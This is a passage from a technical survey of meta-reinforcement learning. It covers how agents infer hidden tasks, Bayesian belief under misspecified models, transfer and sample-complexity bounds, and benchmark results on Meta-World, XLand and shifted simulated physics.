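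Over the same period, the models attended less to the words of the task description and more to the current observation. Attention weights are weak evidence by themselves, because later words in the input can also carry information about the task. Stronger evidence comes from a model that Liu and colleagues trained on demonstrations that restate the task before every action. In one case, the model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, so the task could be read from its output without a probe, but it then put the phone it was holding in the drawer.

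Their remedy compares how well the model predicts a recorded response under the original task and under a similar but different one. If the relative gap is smaller than it was before fine-tuning, the training loss increases. The remedy made Qwen3-8B less likely to repeat the old action and raised its average success on unfamiliar task types from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent.

Reinforcement learning, like imitation, may make an agent more likely to repeat the old action. This happened to one small model that Liu and colleagues trained this way. An agent that learns by trial and error has some protection, because its own mistakes take it into situations that demonstrations leave out. But if it trains only on tasks that stay fixed for a whole episode, it can still learn to treat its past actions as proof of what to do next.

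An agent without a task label has no instruction to change, so the equivalent test is to switch the dynamics partway through while keeping the agent's state and memory as they were, as OpenAI did with the robot hand. OpenAI drew the new dynamics from the same ranges used in training, so the hand's recovery is evidence that it could adjust from one familiar set of dynamics to another. Testing it on unfamiliar dynamics would require values outside those ranges.

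## What theory says about tasks absent from training

Suppose the agent has learned the exact slip rates of the two slippery floors from earlier, 0.1 and 0.4. It then walks onto a third floor with a slip rate of 0.25. Its belief covers only the two floors it knows, so it can never recognise the new one.

On this floor, the evidence from slips and safe steps favours 0.4 by an average of 0.25 × 1.386 − 0.75 × 0.4055 = 0.042 nats per step. After about 108 steps, the total averages 4.6 nats, or odds of 99 to 1 in favour of 0.4, which is the wrong answer.

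Individual runs vary a lot around that average. After 108 steps, about 29 per cent still favour 0.1, and it takes roughly 1,800 steps for 99 per cent to favour 0.4.

The evidence also makes the agent's predictions worse. At even odds, it predicts a slip with probability 0.25, which happens to be correct. Once it is sure the probability is 0.4, it expects 60 per cent more slips than occur.

The agent has enough data to detect a mismatch. A floor with a slip rate of 0.4 should produce about 43 slips in 108 steps, but the agent typically sees 27, which would happen on such a floor only about once in a thousand runs. However, the belief update divides by the sum over all known tasks, which preserves how well each task fits relative to the others but discards how badly they all fit. To detect the mismatch, the agent would need a separate check on its prediction errors, as Zintgraf and colleagues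 suggested for VariBAD.

A wrong belief can still lead to the right action. In the icy shortcut example, the dry route, which earns 8 points per trip, is the better choice at a slip rate of 0.25, and an agent that is sure the rate is 0.4 takes it. The shortcut is better when the slip rate is below 0.20, and the evidence fits 0.1 better than 0.4 when the rate is below 0.226. An agent with plenty of evidence therefore chooses wrongly only when the rate is between 0.20 and 0.226, and it then loses at most 0.26 points per trip.

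This works because the best route on one of the known floors is also best, or nearly so, on every floor in between. Now suppose the agent can also cross the ice slowly, which earns 9.2 points, or 5.2 if it slips. Crossing slowly is the best choice at a slip rate of 0.25, where it averages 8.2 points. It is not the best choice at 0.1 or 0.4, so an agent that is certain which known floor it is on won't choose it.

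### The nearest familiar task

The slip example follows a general rule. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk was the first to study what happens to a Bayesian belief as data accumulate when the truth is not among the candidates. His 1966 result is that the belief concentrates on the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

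KL(P ‖ Pₘ) = Σ P(x) ln [ P(x) / Pₘ(x) ]

Here P(x) is the true probability of outcome *x*, and Pₘ(x) is its probability under task *m*. The new floor's divergence is 0.050 nats from 0.4 and 0.092 nats from 0.1, which gives the difference of 0.042 nats per step above. So 0.4 is nearer by this measure, even though 0.25 is halfway between the two rates. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a similar result for much richer sets of candidates. The rule needs some technical conditions, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples where the usual conditions are not enough.

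When two candidate tasks are equally close to the true one, the agent's belief never settles. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, discuss a reasoner that allows only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. If the true probability is 0.5, the evidence favours neither candidate on average, but random fluctuations still accumulate. After 100 observations, the odds exceed 99 to 1 for one candidate or the other in about 76 per cent of runs. High confidence therefore doesn't show that the agent has found a good match.

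These results treat the data as given, whereas an agent's actions affect what it observes. Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extended the idea to this case. Their measure of distance is

K(m) = Σ w(s, a) KL( P(· | s, a) ‖ Pₘ(· | s, a) )

where w(s, a) is the share of time the agent spends taking action *a* in state *s*. If the agent's behaviour settles down, its belief covers only the tasks with the smallest K(m). Which familiar task is nearest can thus depend on where the agent goes.

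For example, suppose a new floor has a slip rate of 0.1 on tiles and 0.4 on wood, but the agent was trained only on floors with a single rate throughout. Its belief converges on a rate of 0.4 for the whole floor if it spends more than 42 per cent of its steps on wood, and on 0.1 if it spends less.

The agent's behaviour may never settle. Suppose the wooden route is shorter, so the agent takes it when it thinks the floor is safe and keeps to the tiles otherwise. Walking on wood makes it think the floor is slippery, so it returns to the tiles, where it starts to think the floor is safe again. It keeps switching forever, but the share of steps on wood approaches 42 per cent. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, analyse such cases by tracking how often the agent takes each action. They find problems where the actions never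 converge but their frequencies do, and others where the frequencies don't converge either.

### When a small difference costs little

Even the most similar training task may differ greatly from the task the agent faces. Whether a policy for one task works in another depends on how much the two differ. *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues, 2020) gives bounds for families of tasks that share a reward function.

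A hidden-parameter block MDP is a hidden-parameter MDP in which the agent sees rich observations, such as camera images, instead of the state. Many images can show the same state, but each image comes from only one state. The agent therefore has to learn which images show the same state, as well as how the dynamics depend on the hidden parameter θ.

The bounds assume that θ varies smoothly with the dynamics. Zhang and colleagues define the distance between two tasks as the largest difference between their next-state distributions over all states and actions, and they train the numbers that represent θ to match it. They measure the difference by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so landing a centimetre further on counts as a small change. If the states are directly visible and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best achievable returns in tasks *i* and *j*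 satisfy

|V*ᵢ − V*ⱼ| ≤ γ ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖ / (1 − γ)²

The best policy for task *i* then achieves a return in task *j* that is at most twice this bound below the best achievable there, because the policy's own return also changes by no more than the bound between the two tasks.

Their transfer bound for learned representations adds three errors to the distance between the tasks. Two are the errors in reward and in dynamics from treating different images as equivalent, and the third is the error in the estimate of θ. In the main text, the dynamics term has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ), but the appendix bound above has two, and an example shows that two are necessary. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step until it falls, and nothing afterwards. In one task it never falls, and in the other it falls with probability 0.01 per step. With γ = 0.9, its expected returns are 10 and 9.17. The difference is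 0.83, which is more than the 0.09 that one factor would allow but within the 0.9 that two allow.

The proof also requires nearby states to have similar values. This condition fails for a robot on a narrow ledge, where landing a centimetre further could mean a fall. Zhang and colleagues address this with a representation that places states close together only if they lead to similar rewards and similar next states.

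The training method only approximates these assumptions. Finding the largest difference over all states and actions takes too much computation, so the method uses an average over the states the agent visits. It also requires a record of which environment each training transition came from.

Another of their bounds depends on how often the agent has tried each action in each abstract state, with the data from all training tasks pooled, and does not depend directly on the number of tasks. With γ = 0.9, 100 abstract states and 4 actions, the agent must try the rarest combination of state and action about 48,000 times to keep the sampling error below 1 point out of a possible 10, with 95 per cent confidence. The bound assumes independent samples, but consecutive steps of an episode are not independent. It also still includes the error in θ, so more data from familiar tasks won't help if the agent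 misjudges a new one.

Nakhaei and colleagues isolate the effect of that misjudgement in an agent that uses a context encoder. Let ε_R be the largest change in the model's predicted reward when it receives the encoder's estimate *z* in place of the true task. Let ε_P be the largest change in its predicted next-state probabilities, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. Then

extra value error ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)²

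where R_max is the largest possible reward. The second term has two factors of 1/(1 − γ) because each wrong transition can affect all later rewards, and there is a chance of a wrong transition at every step.

Suppose the reward predictions are perfect, and let ε_P = 0.01 and R_max = 1. With γ = 0.9, the extra error is at most 0.9, out of a maximum possible return of 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees almost nothing. Lowering that bound to 1 would require an ε_P of about 0.0001.

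Part of this sensitivity is real. For example, an ε_P of 0.01 could mean that the model predicts the robot will never fall when it actually falls with probability 0.005 per step. With γ = 0.99, this small error makes the model overestimate the return by 33 points.

The bound limits the error in the estimated value of a fixed policy, not the reward an agent loses by choosing a worse policy. More importantly for unseen tasks, it assumes the encoder's estimate is already good. If an agent assigns probability 1 to a slip rate of 0.4 when the true rate is 0.25, ε_P is 0.30. Even with γ = 0.9, the bound is then 27, although the error cannot exceed 10.

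Nakhaei and colleagues also estimated how much error came from each part of their system by training extra networks that received the true task. In most experiments, inferring the task caused more error than compressing the state or modelling the dynamics. They measured this on the same transitions they used for training, so the result doesn't show how large the error would be on a new task.

### How many training tasks are enough

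An agent could avoid the mistake on the slippery floor if its prior included rates between 0.1 and 0.4. If it initially treated every slip rate as equally likely and then saw 27 slips in 108 steps, it would estimate the rate at 0.255. The practical question is how to obtain such a prior from a limited number of training tasks.

Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, analyse a method that estimates an unknown task distribution from *n* training tasks drawn from it at random. They describe each task by *d* numbers, place a small Gaussian bump on each training task and average the bumps, a technique called kernel density estimation. The agent then learns the Bayes-optimal policy for this smoothed distribution, which gives some probability to tasks between the training tasks.

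They measure regret, the extra cost on a new task compared with the Bayes-optimal policy for the true distribution. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, it is at most

C T (log n / n)^(α / (2α + d))

where T is the number of steps, and C depends on the largest cost per step and the range of possible tasks, among other things. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly the probability of a task varies as its parameters change. The rate is best when α = 1, and halving the bound then takes about 2^(d+2) times as many training tasks, ignoring the logarithm. That is 8 times as many if only friction varies, 16 times if friction and mass both vary, and 4,096 times with ten parameters. For the walking robot mentioned earlier, with 65 varying parameters, the factor is above 10²⁰.

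The number of training tasks needed grows exponentially with the number of task parameters, because the tasks have to cover the whole parameter space. Ten evenly spaced values cover one parameter reasonably well, but the same spacing requires 100 tasks for two parameters and 1,000 for three.

An earlier method by Tamar and colleagues, which Rimon and colleagues use for comparison, trains a policy with memory directly on the sampled tasks and adds a penalty to limit overfitting. Its bound shrinks like n^(−1/4) for any number of parameters, so halving it takes about 16 times as many tasks. The bound also includes a factor of qᵀ, where *q* is the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same outcome in two tasks. On the slippery floor, *q* is 4 because a slip is four times as likely in one task as in the other, and over ten steps the factor is about a million. If an outcome is possible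 in one task and impossible in another, *q* is infinite and there is no guarantee.

The bound from kernel density estimation grows only linearly with the episode length T, so it is better for long episodes with few parameters. If there are only M possible tasks, the agent can count how often each occurs. The regret then shrinks roughly like √(M/n), where n is the number of training tasks, so quadrupling n roughly halves the regret.

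The number of values needed to distinguish the tasks is what matters in practice. A table of all the transition probabilities may have thousands of entries, even if friction alone determines them. Rimon and colleagues prove a second bound for tasks that lie close to a flat, low-dimensional surface in the parameter space. The exponent then depends on the dimension of that surface, but the bound includes extra error from finding the surface and from tasks that lie off it.

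To test the idea on a curved family of tasks, where the theorem doesn't apply, they smoothed the distribution of VariBAD's task estimates and trained the policy on both real tasks and imaginary ones drawn from the smoothed distribution. The agent had to find a goal hidden somewhere on a half-circle, so one number identifies each task. With 10 training goals, the agent failed on new goals with or without the imaginary tasks. With 20 or 30, the imaginary tasks helped modestly, and with 40, VariBAD was already close to optimal without them.

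All these guarantees cover average performance on new tasks drawn from the training distribution. They support interpolation if the training tasks are dense enough. The bumps add almost no probability for a floor far outside the training range, and the bounds don't guarantee performance on that particular floor.

### Uncertainty when the state is fully visible

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent that can see everything still faces a problem similar to that of a hidden context, because it may not know what an unfamiliar observation means.

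In their example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that always shows the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so it learns to rely on maps. But it may misread the maps of new zoos, and if it reads fewer than 95 per cent of them correctly, looking through the windows would work better, even though that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

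In a similar test, an agent sees one picture of clothing and guesses its label, losing a point for each wrong guess, until it is right or has made 20 guesses. A standard algorithm trained on 10,000 pictures learned to give one fixed answer per picture. When that answer was wrong on a new picture, the agent repeated it until it had used all 20 guesses. Agents that tried other labels after a mistake did just as well in training and better on new pictures.

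As a rough example, suppose an agent chooses among ten labels and gets 90 per cent of new pictures right on its first guess. If it repeats its mistakes, it loses 20 points on each picture it first gets wrong, or 2 points per picture overall. If it instead tries the remaining labels in random order, it averages five wrong guesses on each of those pictures, and its overall loss falls to 0.5 points per picture.

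Ghosh and colleagues formalize this as an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable MDP whose hidden part is whatever the agent has not yet learned about the world. Let D be everything the agent observed in training, and let P(M | D) be the probability that M is the true set of rules, given that evidence. Each M covers every context, including those the agent has never seen. At the start of an episode, the epistemic POMDP draws one M from this distribution and hides it from the agent. A policy's expected return is

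J(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D)

They prove that this equals the policy's expected return at test time if the prior over possible worlds is correct. This condition failed for the agent on the 0.25 floor. When it holds, the best policy for new contexts is the one that solves the epistemic POMDP, and that policy generally needs memory, as it does for any hidden task.

A policy without memory can partly compensate by acting at random. Suppose an agent can guess a picture's label as many times as it needs, and the two possible labels have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. An agent with memory tries the likelier label first and then the other, for an average of 0.2 wrong guesses. An agent without memory does best by choosing each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, here two thirds and one third of the time. It makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

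The randomness has to match the agent's uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues describe a branching maze whose goal is at either the far left or the far right. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first junction and then keeps turning the same way. With ten junctions, it reaches the goal half the time, but if it also turns the wrong way 10 per cent of the time at each later junction, it succeeds only about 19 per cent of the time.

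A policy that is probably optimal can also do badly on average. If an action earns 1 point per step in 99 per cent of possible worlds but loses 200 points per step in the rest, always taking it is probably optimal, yet it loses about 1 point per step on average. The best action under uncertainty may not be optimal in any of the possible worlds, like the slow crossing when the two familiar floors are equally likely.

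Memory alone does not solve the problem. If a recurrent agent learns to label every training picture correctly on its first guess, further training does little to teach it what to do after a mistake. Training therefore has to keep the agent uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, does this by training four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalising each for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy favours any action that at least one of the four favours.

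LEEP was trained on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games. On new levels, it clearly outperformed a standard algorithm in three games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard algorithm ended up worse on new mazes than the random policy it started from, but LEEP did not. But LEEP's combined policy has no memory, so these results support allowing for uncertainty during training but do not test whether an agent can resolve that uncertainty as it acts.

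## Scores on held-out tasks

Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 robot-arm skills, can test an agent on new versions of skills it has practised and on skills it has never practised.

### What each Meta-World set asks for

The Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, the official guide to Meta-World, define these sets of tasks:

| Set | Training | Test | Task label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT10 | 10 skills | the same 10 skills | one-hot vector |
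| MT50 | 50 skills | the same 50 skills | one-hot vector |
| ML1 | one skill, 50 arrangements of object and goal | the same skill, 10 new arrangements | none |
| ML10 | 10 skills | 5 new skills | none |
| ML45 | 45 skills | 5 new skills | none |

An ML1 agent trains on only one skill, so the kind of task is fixed, but the agent has to infer the hidden goal from rewards. In ML10 and ML45, the agent has to work out the kind of task. The designers chose training skills that resemble the test skills, such as opening a door in training and closing one in testing.

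Published accounts disagree about whether an ML10 or ML45 agent can see the goal. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) say the standard practice is to hide the goal's coordinates in ML1 and show them in ML10 and ML45. But in *Meta-World+*, the paper for the current version of the benchmark, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) write that meta-reinforcement learning agents see zeros in place of the goal, and don't mention an exception for ML10 or ML45. Scores obtained under the two conventions aren't comparable, because an agent that can't see the goal has to infer where it is as well as what to do there.

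None of these sets tests only whether an agent can infer the task from dynamics. Meta-World's rewards rise as the gripper gets closer to the object and the object gets closer to the goal, so an agent that takes past rewards as input can use them to tell whether it is getting closer. The objects on the table also give clues to the task before the agent moves.

### New goals and new skills

McLean and colleagues tested two standard methods, RL² and MAML, on the held-out skills of ML10 and ML45. RL² keeps its weights fixed while its hidden state adapts. MAML, a 2017 method, searches for initial weights from which a little ordinary training on a new task produces a good policy. Each agent had ten practice episodes on each test task before scoring began.

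MAML and RL² were each tested with the old and new versions of Meta-World's rewards. MAML with the old rewards, MAML with the new rewards and RL² with the new rewards showed no statistical difference, but RL² with the old rewards did far worse. This probably has little to do with task inference, because RL² takes the raw reward as an input, and the old reward for picking up and placing an object could reach about 1,200 per step, while the new one is at most 10.

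Earlier researchers had often compared scores across the two versions without noticing. This can cause large errors, most clearly on the labelled set MT10, where a method called PaCo succeeded 26.2 per cent of the time with the old rewards and 73.6 per cent with the new ones.

Even the better combinations had only modest success on new skills. McLean and colleagues contrast this with ML1, where only the positions change and current methods struggle less. MAML did about equally well in the test whether it had trained on 10, 25 or 45 skills, but ML10 and ML45 have different test skills, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on more skills.

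The robot can perform the held-out skills, but the agents tested on them lack practice. With the new rewards, a standard algorithm trained on one skill at a time reaches roughly 90 per cent success on at least 45 of the 50 skills after 20 million steps of practice on each.

Success rates also differ widely between skills, which averages don't show. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) reports that MAML succeeded 21.0 per cent of the time on training skills and 13.2 per cent on test skills. The table gives the success rate, in per cent, for each test skill and for the most similar training skill where there is an obvious one.

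| Test skill | Success | Similar training skill | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 42 | Open a door | 80 |
| Sweep an object into a target | 20 | Sweep an object | 25 |
| Open a drawer | 4 | Close a drawer | 55 |
| Place an object on a shelf | 0 | none | |
| Pull a lever | 0 | none | |

CRAFT, the encoder that leaves out actions, also failed almost completely at the last two.

The agent's 4 per cent success rate at opening the drawer fits two explanations. The agent may not have learned to catch the handle and pull, since closing a drawer takes only a push. But the same agent opened doors 80 per cent of the time, which also takes a pull. It may instead have mistaken the new task for the familiar one of closing the drawer, and pushed.

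### Bayesian regression on learned features

VariBAD trains a network to approximate the agent's belief about the task. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) instead makes the task model simple enough for the agent to update its belief exactly. Its agent, GLiBRL, uses a neural network to turn each state and action into a list of features, φ(s, a). The predicted next state is a weighted sum of those features plus noise. Rewards have their own features and weights.

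All tasks share the networks that compute the features, and only the weights differ from task to task. Inferring the task is therefore a linear regression. If the rows of C hold the features of the transitions so far and the rows of S′ hold the next states, the updated estimate of the weights is

M′ = (CᵀC + Ξ)⁻¹ (CᵀS′ + ΞM)

where M is the estimate before any data and Ξ sets how strongly the agent holds to it.

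Suppose an agent predicts a box's acceleration from a single feature, the force on the box. Ignoring friction, the correct weight for that feature is 1 divided by the mass. The agent starts with an estimate of 0.5, which corresponds to a 2-kilogram box, and Ξ is 1. The box's actual mass is 4 kilograms, so a push of 4 newtons accelerates it at 1 metre per second squared. The new estimate is (4 × 1 + 0.5) / (16 + 1) = 0.265, or a mass of 3.8 kilograms. A push of 0.4 newtons would have moved the estimate only to 0.466, or 2.1 kilograms, because weak pushes give little evidence about mass.

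The regression also gives an exact formula for the probability of the data, averaged over all possible weights. GLiBRL trains its features and estimates the amount of noise by raising that probability directly, whereas VariBAD can only raise a lower bound on it.

The policy receives the current state and the estimated weights, rescaled to a bounded length. On ML10, this rescaling accounted for most of the improvement over using the raw estimates. The policy does not receive the uncertainty of the estimate, because You and Kurniawati found that including it made training very unstable. GLiBRL therefore computes an exact belief but passes only part of it to the policy, which could make it harder for the policy to learn when a test action is worthwhile.

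GLiBRL had no practice episodes in its tests, so it had to update its belief about the task during the scored episode. It had the highest overall success of the eight methods compared on both ML10 and ML45, although several of the other scores came from an earlier paper instead of new runs.

The lead varied by benchmark and skill when You and Kurniawati ranked seven of the methods on each skill throughout training, with 1 as the best rank. On ML10, MAML had a slightly better average rank than GLiBRL, 2.25 against 2.50. On ML45, GLiBRL led with 2.32 against MAML's 2.48. GLiBRL did best on closing, locking and unlocking doors, and ranked near the bottom on sweeping.

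The ranks barely distinguish the methods on two skills. Five of the seven methods have the same average rank for placing an object on a shelf, and six of the seven do for picking an object out of a bin. Ties that persist throughout training almost certainly mean that none of the tied methods succeeded. A better way of inferring the task seems to have helped mainly on skills the agents were able to learn.

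Agents that predicted more accurately did not always succeed more often. On ML10, a version of GLiBRL that treats the noise in each dimension separately succeeded more often than the full version, even though its prediction errors were larger. You and Kurniawati suggest that a more successful robot touches more objects, which makes its next state harder to predict.

### A memory that trains during the test

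Najar and colleagues report the highest scores on new skills among the reinforcement learning results here. Their agent, METTA, replaces the hidden state of a recurrent network with a small neural network whose weights change at every step.

From the latest state, action and reward, the agent computes a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*. It then takes one step of gradient descent that makes *f* more likely to return *v* when given *k*:

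Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ − η ∇ ½‖f(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

Here η is the step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to M. The memory's output is f(qₜ), computed with the new weights. In the simplest case, *f* multiplies its input by one number, M. If M starts at 0, with *k* = 1, *v* = 2 and η = 0.5, the first update raises M to 1, and a second identical observation raises it to 1.5. Each repeated observation moves the memory's output closer to *v*.

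Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the networks that produce *k*, *v* and *q* before the test. These networks and the policy then stay fixed, so the changing weights serve the same role as RL²'s hidden state. The weights return to their starting values at the beginning of each episode, but METTA saves the memory's final output as a summary of the episode and uses attention to retrieve relevant summaries in later episodes.

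METTA succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time on the held-out skills of ML10 and ML45, beating the other methods tested, which included RL², VariBAD and AMAGO, by up to about 40 percentage points. All methods had the same amount of training experience, but the others used the default settings from their published code. Najar and colleagues showed every agent the goal and allowed it up to 25 episodes on a test task, so METTA's result can't be compared with GLiBRL's, which came from the first episode.

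METTA's gain seems to have come partly from its summaries of earlier episodes, since its success on ML10's test skills stayed at around 30 per cent without them. The type of memory within an episode also mattered for new skills, even among agents that seemed equally good on the training skills. The agent still learned the training skills when a GRU (a common recurrent network) or Mamba (a newer recurrent design) replaced the self-training memory, but it did substantially worse on new ones. A simplified transformer transferred much better than either.

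### Agents that receive instructions

Newt, the agent that plans with a learned model of 200 tasks, receives a written instruction, so its scores can be compared with those of agents that have to infer the task. Hansen and colleagues tested it on 20 unseen tasks, some of them with unfamiliar robot bodies. Before any practice on them, it averaged 0.192, against 0.013 for an untrained agent. They then trained a separate copy on each task, without demonstrations. After 100,000 steps, the copies averaged 0.868, while agents trained from scratch averaged 0.480.

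The untrained agent is a weak baseline for the zero-shot score because its actions are close to random. The later scores mostly measure how much earlier training speeds up further learning. The 20 tasks also seem fairly easy, because 0.868 is about twice the 0.438 Newt averaged on its training tasks.

*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Newt with MR.Q, an agent that learns to predict next states and rewards. MR.Q doesn't plan with these predictions and uses them only to shape the features from which it chooses its actions. Both agents trained with instructions on 200 tasks for 10 million steps, then moved to 28 held-out tasks.

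| Practice on the new task | MR.Q | Newt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Newt's score of 0.48 here is far below the 0.868 that Hansen and colleagues report, but they trained Newt for 100 million steps and used a different set of test tasks. MR.Q's lead is consistent but not large. It scored higher on 17 of the 28 tasks, and if the two agents were equally good, it would score higher on at least that many by chance about one time in six. The comparison still suggests that planning isn't what makes Newt's training transfer to new tasks.

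### Hidden rules in XLand

Meta-World tests agents on new goal positions or new skills, with nothing in between. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team tried an intermediate step in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The team trained an agent called AdA in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that generates an enormous number of tasks. Each task has its own rules for what happens when certain objects touch, such as two objects vanishing and a third appearing. AdA often couldn't see these rules and had to discover them by bringing objects together.

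AdA's training followed the same principle as RL², with a large transformer as the memory and an automatic curriculum that favoured tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. On held-out tasks, AdA improved over a few attempts about as quickly as human players did.

This is inference from dynamics in the strict sense, but XLand is an easier test of transfer than ML45. A new XLand task combines familiar kinds of rule in a new way, so the agent has to learn the new combination but can move and handle objects much as before.

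Nikulin and colleagues released XLand-MiniGrid in 2023. It applies the design to a simple grid world that runs much faster, and it includes ready-made collections of millions of tasks whose rules and goals the agent doesn't see. McLean and colleagues call for a similar change in robot benchmarks, with many more tasks that fill the gap between ML1 and ML10 and combine skills in more varied ways.

### Unrecognised tasks and missing skills

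An agent can fail at a new task because it hasn't worked out what to do, or because it has no behaviour that would succeed. Let I be its success rate when it relies on its own inference, and let S be the highest success rate that its fixed policy could reach with any task estimate or instruction as input. Its failure rate then splits into two parts:

1 − I = (1 − S) + (S − I)

The first bracket is the part due to missing skill, and the second is the part due to failed recognition. Average scores on ML10 and ML45, including those for MAML and GLiBRL, measure only I. To learn anything about S, researchers have to change the agent's input without changing its policy.

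Hansen and colleagues did this with Newt on ten unseen manipulation tasks. Newt succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time when the instruction named the unfamiliar object to push, and 21.0 per cent of the time when they replaced the object's name with "cube", which was wrong but familiar from training. The policy and the objects were the same in both tests, so S is at least 21.0 per cent, and at least 20.7 points of the failure came from how Newt responded to the instruction. Better wording might raise the success rate further, or Newt might lack the skill to succeed in the other 79 per cent of attempts.

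Picking up objects gave the opposite result. Newt succeeded 10.5 per cent of the time when the instruction named the object accurately and never when it used "cube". Perhaps the familiar word triggered a grasp that fits only cubes. Newt was trained on only one fixed instruction for each of its 200 tasks, so it had little chance to learn which words matter for which movements.

Researchers can run a similar test on an agent that receives no instructions if it acts on an explicit estimate of the task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such an agent, MetaBFM, and adds random noise to the agent's estimate so that the agent tries a wider range of behaviours. On ML45's 45 training skills, a fairly large amount of noise worsened performance in the second episode but let success keep rising through 25 episodes. On the five held-out skills, success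 stayed near zero at every noise level.

If MetaBFM had a suitable behaviour for some estimate near its own, adding more noise to its estimate should sometimes have produced that behaviour. The result therefore suggests that MetaBFM lacks the skill, though the right estimate could be further away than the noise reached. This result applies only to MetaBFM's pure inference mode.

Najar and colleagues switched off METTA's memory updates within episodes but kept its summaries of earlier episodes. This made little difference on ML10's held-out skills. On pushing in ML1, where the goal is hidden, the success rate was much lower in the first episode and still hadn't caught up with the unmodified agent's after 25 episodes. ML1 requires no new skill, so the missing updates must have hurt the agent's ability to infer where the goal was.

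They conclude that with a visible goal, ML10 mainly requires the agent to recognise the kind of task, which is easy once it has learned to. That would make missing skill the main reason for METTA's remaining failures. But if recognition were that easy, one episode should be enough, yet summaries of earlier episodes raised success from about 30 to over 50 per cent. The agent must be learning something from its attempts that it can't get from a quick look at the table, perhaps which of its familiar movements earns a reward on the new object.

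Records of where an agent goes can also reveal a failure of inference, since an agent that repeats a failed search is not using the evidence that the goal is elsewhere. In another of their tests, a point has to find a hidden goal in a small maze and is rewarded only on arrival. The 24 test tasks use new starting points and goals, but movement works as it did in training. Partway through training, METTA covered 45 per cent of the maze in an average episode, and the cells it visited overlapped by 79 per cent from one episode to the next. TrMRL, a transformer agent, covered 33 per cent with an overlap of 100 per cent, so it searched the same cells every time.

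Giving the agent examples of a new skill largely removes the need to recognise it. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports results for DAMI, an imitation-learning method. After fine-tuning on a few examples, DAMI succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time on ML10's new skills and 37.5 per cent on ML45's, compared with 87.2 and 79.1 per cent on the skills from its main training. Because the agent had just trained on the new task, a failure to recognise it can hardly explain these gaps of 30 and 42 points.

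## Shifted dynamics in simulation and on robots

An agent that fails at a new Meta-World skill may have misidentified the task or may lack the skill. Researchers can largely rule out the second explanation by keeping the skill the same and changing only the physics, for example by adding a heavier load to a robot that can already walk. The new physics can be within the training range, outside it, or change partway through an episode.

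### Inside and outside the training range

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) ran an early systematic test of interpolation and extrapolation. They made three versions of each of six simulated control problems. In the fixed version of one problem, a pendulum always has length 1. The random version draws a length between 0.75 and 1.25 for each episode, and the extreme version draws one from 0.5 to 0.75 or from 1.25 to 1.5.

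The interpolation score is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the random version. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates, for agents trained on the fixed version and tested on the random one, trained on the fixed version and tested on the extreme one, and trained on the random version and tested on the extreme one. The first two rates come from agents trained without variation. The table gives average success in per cent. A2C and PPO are standard learning algorithms.

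| Agent | Fixed | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, no memory | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| A2C, recurrent | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| PPO, no memory | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO, recurrent | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Every agent did worse at extrapolation than at interpolation, and RL², the only method tested that was designed to adapt, did worse than plain agents without memory. But RL² also did badly on the fixed version, where it had nothing to infer, so its main problem was failing to learn the basic skill. On the pendulum, where RL² with A2C did learn the skill, it scored 99.8 per cent for interpolation and 81.8 per cent for extrapolation. Ni and colleagues' later work on tuning suggests better implementations would have narrowed the gap.

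### World models and the true context

Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, asked how much an agent gains from knowing the physics exactly. They used Dreamer, which learns a recurrent world model and trains its policy on episodes that the model simulates. Their version, cRSSM, gives the true context to the model, the actor and the critic. As a control, they trained ordinary Dreamer on the same varied physics without the context. Ordinary Dreamer has memory, so it could still infer the physics.

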